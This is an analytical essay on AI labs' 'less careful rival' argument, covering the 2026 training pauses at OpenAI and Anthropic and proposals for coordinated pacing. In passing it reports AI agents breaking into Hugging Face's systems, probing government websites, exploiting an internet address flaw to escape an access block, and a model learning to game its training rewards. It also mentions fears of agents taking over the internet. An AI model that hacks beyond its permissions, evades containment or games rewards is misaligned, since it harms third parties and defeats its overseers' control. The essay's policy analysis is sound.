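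None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. If an auditor found that a model was dangerous and told the board, the directors would have to decide whether to delay it while their competitors carried on. The accord gives them better information for that decision, but it does not require the other signatories to wait.

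## The claim that a less careful rival would build it instead

If a lab's directors delayed a dangerous model, a less careful competitor might release one first. People in the industry have used this argument for more than a decade, at first to justify founding new labs and later to justify keeping them at the front of the field. Citing it makes a lab sound less selfish than worrying about its share price would.

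### Three labs and the rivals they feared

In 2015 the feared rival was Google, which had bought DeepMind, a London lab trying to build AGI, in 2014. Musk later said he had fallen out with Larry Page over the dangers of AI, and that Page had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

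That email is one of many that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk soon cited the threat from DeepMind as a reason to spend money. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he said the company had no chance of mattering next to DeepMind unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. Three months later OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm, and that summer Microsoft invested $1 billion.

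The founders also came to fear each other. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that he and Brockman shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". So they thought it was a bad idea to give Musk enough control over OpenAI to become a dictator himself. DeepMind was an unlikely example of a careless rival, since its co-founder Shane Legg had told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

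Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google. Amodei and his co-founders later left because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). They started Anthropic in 2021 and had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022, but they did not release it, partly because they feared setting off a race. OpenAI, by then the less careful rival, set one off anyway when it released ChatGPT that November.

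Musk used the argument again in 2023, this time against both Google and OpenAI. He registered xAI in March, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When he announced the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. Two years later, xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI for releasing its next model without a safety report.

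In eight years, the number of well-funded labs openly pursuing AGI grew from one to at least four. The founders of each new lab said they were making AI safer, but each lab also gave the others another competitor to worry about.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise follows from the less-careful-rival argument, because a lab that only wants AGI to be in careful hands should not mind if another careful developer builds it first.

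OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, after its board fired Altman. Sutskever, then a board member, later testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that the directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but others were more supportive. The proposal went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. It arose from a dispute over whether the board could trust Altman, not from a belief among the directors that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

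OpenAI can easily avoid applying the clause, because it decides for itself whether a rival is careful, shares its values and is close to success. It also doesn't have to help a rival if it expects to build AGI first. Amodei's February 2026 forecast of "a country of geniuses" was close to the Charter's example, and by May many people thought Anthropic was ahead. OpenAI kept competing, and by September its own leaders were talking about AGI's arrival, according to Axios.

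### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei made the current version of the argument in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers" (Amodei, 2026). He added that building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic had looked for a middle way that would let it be careful and still succeed commercially. The rival in this version is a government such as China's, which one American lab cannot restrain by example.

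In November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and match its responsible practices to compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also denied that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

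Amodei conceded "a real tension" in this strategy, because the leading company has the most influence over others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he added that a company behind the leader can still raise standards, though less powerfully. His theory is therefore a good reason for Anthropic to be a serious competitor, but a weaker one for it to be first.

Anthropic has sometimes made a stronger claim. After the White House accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the remark in a list of nine criticisms. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled this better.

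### What has to be true

Someone who joins the race for this reason relies on four premises:

1. The rival would build the technology anyway.
2. The rival is worse.
3. The careful lab can stay ahead and still be careful.
4. By taking part, the careful lab does not speed things up so much that it cancels the benefit.

Holding back has not usually stopped rivals, as Google and Anthropic found in 2022. But Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 because they assumed somebody would build AGI, and acting on that assumption helped make it true. Holding back may also delay a technology that a rival would eventually build. Without ChatGPT, Google would surely have released a chatbot eventually, but perhaps a year or two later, which would have given the field more time for safety research.

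Whether a rival is less careful depends on the rival and the danger. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei treated this as a warning to the whole industry and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, graded the labs on safety, giving Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D. These grades are old and partly a matter of opinion, but they suggest that the three leading labs differed less from each other than from some of the companies behind them.

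Altman's call for a slower pace also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI does not care about the danger. The premise is stronger when the rival is an authoritarian government, because it could be very careful about accidents and still use AI to control its people.

Anthropic found early on that staying at the frontier takes money. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls joining the company in October 2022, when it had about 40 people, and hoping to help decide how AI could do the most good. Instead, the company was pursuing "boring use cases like automating customer support". It wanted revenue so it could raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. Vendrov was junior, stayed only a few months and wrote from memory, but the plan closely resembles the one in Anthropic's share prospectus four years later.

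A less careful rival can lead a lab to lower its safety standards, even if nobody at the lab wants to. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety policy allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the risk had really changed and would keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

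A new lab's effect on how fast the others move is the hardest to measure. The clearest example of this effect is Google's code red after ChatGPT. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks Anthropic has had a similar effect by advancing the frontier itself, helping Chinese labs that learn from its models, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. But nobody knows how fast those companies would have moved without Anthropic.

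### Weighing the benefit against the speed-up

In an invented example, the chance of disaster is 20% if the less careful rival builds advanced AI first and 10% if the careful lab does. If the careful lab joins the race and has a 40% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 16%. But the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work. If that adds more than four percentage points to the risk, the careful lab raises the overall risk by joining.

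In general, joining helps only if q × g is greater than s, where q is the careful lab's chance of winning, g is how many percentage points riskier the rival is, and s is how many percentage points the speed-up adds to the risk. The table shows the highest s at which joining would do no net harm.

| How much riskier the rival is | If the careful lab has a 25% chance of winning | If it has a 40% chance |
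|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 points | 2.5 points | 4 points |
| 20 points | 5 points | 8 points |

If the careful lab's example lowered the danger from its rival's AI by three percentage points, as in Amodei's race to the top, joining would reduce the risk by 5.8 points instead of four, before counting the speed-up. Without that effect, if the lab had to cut corners to keep up and the danger from its own AI rose from 10% to 15%, the benefit of joining would fall from four points to two.

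The result depends heavily on how much worse the rival is. A lab has to estimate this for itself, and a high estimate makes its work look more valuable.

### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train AI to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He quit about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, in late November 2026. He wrote that he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed" (Zarkesh, 2026).

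Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that it hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he does not accuse the company of greed. In his view, the sincerity itself causes the problem. If the staff believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromising on safety to stay ahead becomes easier to justify. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

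He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should try to make models more capable at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also says competitive pressure weakened some safety policies, though he gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices.

Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of other labs, especially of Altman and OpenAI, because it justifies its speed largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. That justification weakens if the company comes to think better of its competitors. Individual researchers face the same incentive. Someone who has devoted their career to doing good would find it very painful to conclude that their work had done harm, so it is easier to keep believing that a rival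 would have done worse.

The same incentive could make a promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter useless, because a lab that always thinks badly of its rivals will never find one it thinks deserves its help.

Other accounts of Anthropic fit parts of this description. Vendrov remembers having doubts in 2022 but being unable to win any of the arguments. IT之家 reports that Zarkesh had already called the culture a "hive mind" while he worked there. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), citing The Washington Post, describes Amodei leading the staff through essays, long memos and talks they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". But two of these three accounts come from people who were unhappy enough to leave, and people with an incentive to distrust a rival may still be right to distrust it.

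In the letter, Zarkesh treated a recent OpenAI disclosure as a test of trust. OpenAI had published how well its base models (models at an early stage of training) predict text, which labs usually keep secret because it indicates how fast they are progressing. Such a measure could help labs agree on a speed limit. Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might favour this measure out of self-interest, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

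Amodei mentioned the disclosure in a single sentence of his November essay. Zarkesh considered this dismissive and wrote that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. This is a serious objection to the race to the top, which works only if other labs are willing to learn from Anthropic. The objection applies less to hiring, since a company might copy a rival's policy to attract researchers even if its managers disliked the rival. But a joint slowdown would need more goodwill, because each lab would have to trust the others to respect the spirit of the agreement as well as the letter.

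### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a thread on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was narrower than the headlines suggested. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked there for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that it might do so later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh made much the same observation two months later.

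Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have started to vest, so he had nothing to gain from promoting the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but if anything they gave him a reason not to criticize OpenAI.

The less-careful-rival argument also applies to a single researcher. If Coxon did not do the work, Anthropic could hire someone less worried about it. But a large lab can replace one researcher in a few weeks, so he may have had more influence by leaving. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon and that Senator Sanders cited his concerns while promising a bill to pause AI development.

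Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, also wrote that Coxon was correct. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He had already written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), posted under his username, that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones.

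His reply shows a limit of the argument, which only requires the careful lab to be safer than its rival. That lab may still not be very safe. In the invented example, it would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A person could accept all four premises and still think that nobody should take such a risk.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports. But according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei replied that Coxon had not been talking mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately.

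### The best case for staying

The argument is stronger for an existing lab than for a new one, so founding Anthropic could have been a mistake even if closing it now would be too. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Meta would hire its researchers, and other companies would rent most of its data centres. Its customers would move to its rivals and pay for their next models. The field would slow down somewhat, because the most capable lab would no longer be pushing the others, but probably by less than it sped up when Anthropic joined. The world would also lose a company that has campaigned for regulation.

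Working at the frontier also gives safety researchers useful models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could hardly act or deceive anyone. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and the labs that build them can examine how they were trained as well as how they behave. Outside researchers could do some of this work if labs gave them enough access.

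The order in which AI companies adopted safety policies offers some support for Amodei's idea of a race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published rules linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own version that December and Google DeepMind did in May 2024, when 16 companies also promised to set similar rules. Anthropic cannot take all the credit, though, because the research group METR had helped develop the idea and governments were asking for such policies.

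The White House accord is a weaker example. Earlier in September 2026, Amodei had committed Anthropic to working with embedded outside evaluators, and he notes that the accord called for similar steps across the industry. But the White House may have been responding to the summer's incidents rather than to Anthropic.

Amodei also answered critics by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money. In his reply to Calvin, he cited its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety and transparency, when regulation was unpopular. He believes these and similar choices far outweigh the items on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that they cost Anthropic substantially, but thinks it had little choice in several cases. If a company gives up money to be careful, it is at least not using its rivals as an excuse to do whatever earns the most.

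Most of this defence would hold if Anthropic were in second or third place. It could still study powerful models, publish safety techniques and support new laws. Even Zarkesh thinks the company is now in "an extraordinary position" to influence AI for the better. He wants it to stop basing its case on a low opinion of everyone else. If its rivals are nearly as careful, Anthropic would give up little safety by letting one of them lead. It would also have more reason to trust them to keep an agreement.

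Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, is not sure whether the prospect of others building something less safely makes it moral to build it yourself when it threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. A lab with that duty would have to work for limits that slowed its rivals too, even if it lost the lead as a result.

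## When labs held back in 2026: what it cost them

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their most important work in 2026, and neither lost its place at the frontier. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of what a leading lab loses by slowing down, but the test is rough because they were short and the two companies' pauses sometimes overlapped.

A lab trains a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the lab rewards it for succeeding. The model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both labs identified this as one source of the year's accidents.

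| When | Lab | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks, and most new product features | About a month for the tasks |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | 11 days |
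| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's two pauses

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was internally testing several of its models with weaker restrictions on hacking. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy.

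On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could test the new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers also continued.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026, so $15 million would be about four hours of revenue.

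Monitoring could cost far more over time. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A lab that spent $1 billion running models under this system would spend about another $200 million monitoring them. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) calls this "a substantial compute tax", though it does not apply to everything OpenAI runs.

The pause did not visibly hurt sales. OpenAI announced Astra in early September, about two weeks after disclosing the pause, and the model impressed users. The company's annualized revenue rose 77% in the third quarter. But customers could still buy the existing models during the pause, so any loss would have come later, through a delayed or weaker successor.

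OpenAI's reputation may even have improved. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised the pause. Just before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had published a report concluding that it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed its stated safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

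Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. His judgement goes against the common assumption that a lab has to race to keep its staff, since some researchers care more about working somewhere careful than about being first.

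The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The main cause seems to have been another incident. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that experimental models had used a flaw in the internet's address system to get around a block on outside access.

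Radar Digital reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. If so, OpenAI stopped training about five days before telling the public. It first announced the restart on 23 October, with internet access barred during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

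In those same weeks OpenAI was trying to raise money at a $1.4 trillion valuation, and by late October it had accepted $1.25 trillion. The report that its revenue was lower than investors had thought is a more obvious explanation for the lower valuation than an 11-day pause, though investors may have considered both.

### Anthropic's freeze and delay

Anthropic had slowed some of its work months before the Hugging Face hack. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. By spring, staff were creating reinforcement learning tasks faster than they could check them. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

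That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Revenue still grew about 144% from the first quarter to the second.

Growth then fell to 47% in the third quarter, when some users were disappointed with Anthropic's models. The April freeze might have contributed to that disappointment by delaying improvements. It might also have made the models better, because Anthropic fixed broken tasks that would have led them to develop bad habits. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger because they don't know what Anthropic would have released without the freeze.

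In August Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, after Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests. It disclosed this on 31 August. The pause probably overlapped with the days when Anthropic was arguing that its most capable models didn't need a pause, so it differed from OpenAI less than it appeared to.

The next delay was Anthropic's first as a public company. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It might extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January, according to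 Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

The delay did not affect the models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Its cost does not appear to be public, but we can make a rough guess. If the next model would raise revenue by 20% from $17.0 billion a quarter, receiving that extra income six weeks late would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion. The cost would be much higher if customers left for a rival during those weeks and did not come back.

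Anthropic also has to keep paying for computing power. It has $70.7 billion due in the year after September, or about $8 billion every six weeks. Most of that isn't wasted, since the same chips can serve customers or run safety experiments. But a company with such large bills will find it hard to wait very long.

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that morning, a gain of about $105 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation from the share sale. Heath had expected a "strong market reaction", presumably a fall, if OpenAI had made its August changes as a public company. Investors may have thought that a safer model would sell better, or that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait.

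Investors may also have been reacting to rumours over the weekend, reported by Nolan, that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. Such a rumour could push the shares up because it suggests very capable technology, so the 7% rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay itself.

### Short pauses, made together

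OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in the summer, so neither gained several weeks on the other. This was not quite what the labs had feared, which was slowing down while their rivals carried on. A lab that stopped alone for half a year would be a much better test of that fear, but no leading lab did so.

The pauses were also much shorter than the slowdown Amodei thinks would help. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Even one year is almost nine times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. A lab may get through a six-week delay easily and still lose most of its customers during a year-long one.

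Rapid growth makes losses hard to see. If OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing entirely during its two-week pause and then resumed growing at its usual rate, the pause would have cut the quarter's growth from about 96% to the actual 77%. That would be a serious loss, but outsiders would still have seen a company growing very fast. Astra's release and the hacking scandal also affected sales that quarter.

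Progress across the year did not obviously slow either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. But this finding is about pretraining, and OpenAI's first pause was in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much faster the company would have moved without stopping.

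The companies themselves think holding back hurt them. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It made this argument in an essay asking for rules that would also bind its competitors, so it had a reason to emphasize the disadvantage. It probably lost some research time, but its published results don't show a loss of customers.

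### Promises that became weaker

Although labs paused more often, some of their promises to pause weakened. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had barred the company from training models above a certain level unless suitable safety measures were already in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that rule, Firstpost reports.

Under the new version, Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

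Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company stopping training would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic said its new policy separated what the company could achieve alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. It also promised to be more open about its plans and risks.

Anthropic had a point, because a promise it would break under pressure is worth little. But the new conditions would let a lab in second place continue, however dangerous its work. If several labs adopted the same rule while they were about equally advanced, each could truthfully say that it was not clearly in the lead, and none would have to stop.

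Amodei made a simpler promise in November. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This promise doesn't depend on who is leading, but it would apply only in a much more extreme situation. A lab could think safe AI was possible and still be training a model it did not know how to make safe.

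OpenAI reasoned similarly in April 2025, when it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful rival and promised to tell the public if it did. If a dangerous system is already available, one company's safeguards prevent less harm, but the company still loses customers because of them.

Under both policies, a lab's duties depend partly on what its rivals do. A lab that only has to match its competitors doesn't have to do much if they are careless. And if one lab lowers its standards, others may be allowed to lower theirs.

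Anthropic also reversed a rule about data retention, which means keeping records of how customers use a model. These records let a lab look for misuse it missed at first, but many businesses don't want a supplier to store confidential material. Mowshowitz listed complaints about data retention among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. A lab can lose sales over such a safety rule even when its model is as good as any other, because customers can choose a rival that doesn't keep their data.

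### What 1,171 employees asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should decide the pace of AI development. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause development, and promised to help create a credible way to do so. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

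By July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together.

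They asked only that the US government back international work on such tools, including the technical means and the rules for using them. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. A government could meet the whole request by funding research into how to measure models and check on training runs, even if it never used the results.

The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki from OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Such people could have slowed their own companies' work without Washington's help, but one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI lab Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

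OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Nolan writes that some people in the industry saw the summer's pauses as a result of it. The hacking incidents seem a better explanation, since each lab was fixing problems in its own systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Rivals cannot plan around a voluntary pause, because the lab can end it at any time.

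### Amodei's three steps

Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. He worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to act |
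|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside a lab, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety promises | Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other labs |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | The other labs, with support from their governments |
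| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones | The United States, China and others |

The one unilateral step is meant to let outsiders confirm that a lab is keeping its promises, though it does not slow anything down by itself. Without that confirmation, no lab could trust the others in the second step. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. The second step needs governments partly because competitors who agree to hold back their products might break competition law.

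In his second essay, Amodei proposed making these ideas law. To slow the use of AI to improve AI, he also proposed requiring labs to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day wait whenever it trained a model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

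If a lab needed 90 days to build each new model with the help of the last one, it would build about four a year. A 14-day wait would cut that to three and a half, and a 90-day wait would cut it to two. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could use the older model while they waited. One company could therefore try Anthropic's version without falling far behind, but the wait is too short to slow the field much.

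Amodei still thinks that stopping completely would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve that lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. If they are right, the national lead gives the labs some time they could use for safety.

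### OpenAI's proposed measure

Any joint limit needs a number that all the labs can measure. In November, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Text consists of tokens, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The lab averages this over the whole text. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

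Pachocki expected OpenAI's models to show new and unpredictable abilities when their loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that labs promise not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measures, until they had reached a particular safety milestone. One example of such a milestone was a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, a method he expected to become less reliable.

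Such a window might allow little time, judging by Cotra and Denain's figures. From 2022 to early 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year, so going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months. Since then it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, so the same drop would take less than seven weeks.

A model's loss, or prediction error, is difficult to compare between labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 14. If one lab divides the paragraph into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second model looks much more advanced. Labs could fix this by averaging over letters instead of tokens, but they would also have to test their models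 on the same text, and OpenAI used its own private code.

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different skills at hacking or research. A lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, so the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover those improvements.

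Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures helped its competitors, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded to OpenAI's disclosure on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, which had also been secret. The release came within two weeks of Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic had been dismissive.

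### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect the leading labs of wanting rules that would protect them from competition. Anthropic's June call for the option to slow down came three days after its move to go public, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and TechRadar covered the call under the line "they want to build a moat". Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's shareholders could find that reassuring, but start-ups competing for its customers will not.

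Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on how it is designed. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale, its rival's scores 70, and both gain 10 points a month, so the rival is three months behind. If the rules cap scores at 120, the leader stops after two months and the rival catches up three months later. If the rules instead halve everyone's speed, the gap stays at 30 points and the rival is now six months behind.

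Pachocki's common limits are more like the ceiling, so they would hurt the leader most. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a lab further back could ignore it. Neither design would do much to protect OpenAI or Anthropic from Google, or even Meta.

New companies have more reason to worry about the cost of audits and inspections. If these cost $20 million a year, OpenAI could pay for them with about five hours of revenue, but a start-up with $50 million in annual sales would spend 40% of its revenue on them. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which small companies can rarely afford to train.

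Companies in quite different positions supported a slower pace. Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call in September. Musk's lab had fallen behind by then, so he might gain if the leading labs had to wait. Hassabis had said in January that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. A Google researcher who signed the July statement named him among the leaders who wanted to be able to slow down. It would be strange if they all wanted the same rules to protect their positions, since a rule that protected one would often hurt another.

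Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown. He had said in 2025 that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei angrily denied. Huang also said that anyone who wanted to develop AI safely should do it in the open. Nvidia sells chips to all the labs and would probably sell fewer if they agreed to train less, so Huang has at least as strong a commercial interest as the people he criticizes. But his argument about openness is reasonable, and it supports letting outside evaluators into the labs even if nobody slows down.

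## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a joint slowdown would change

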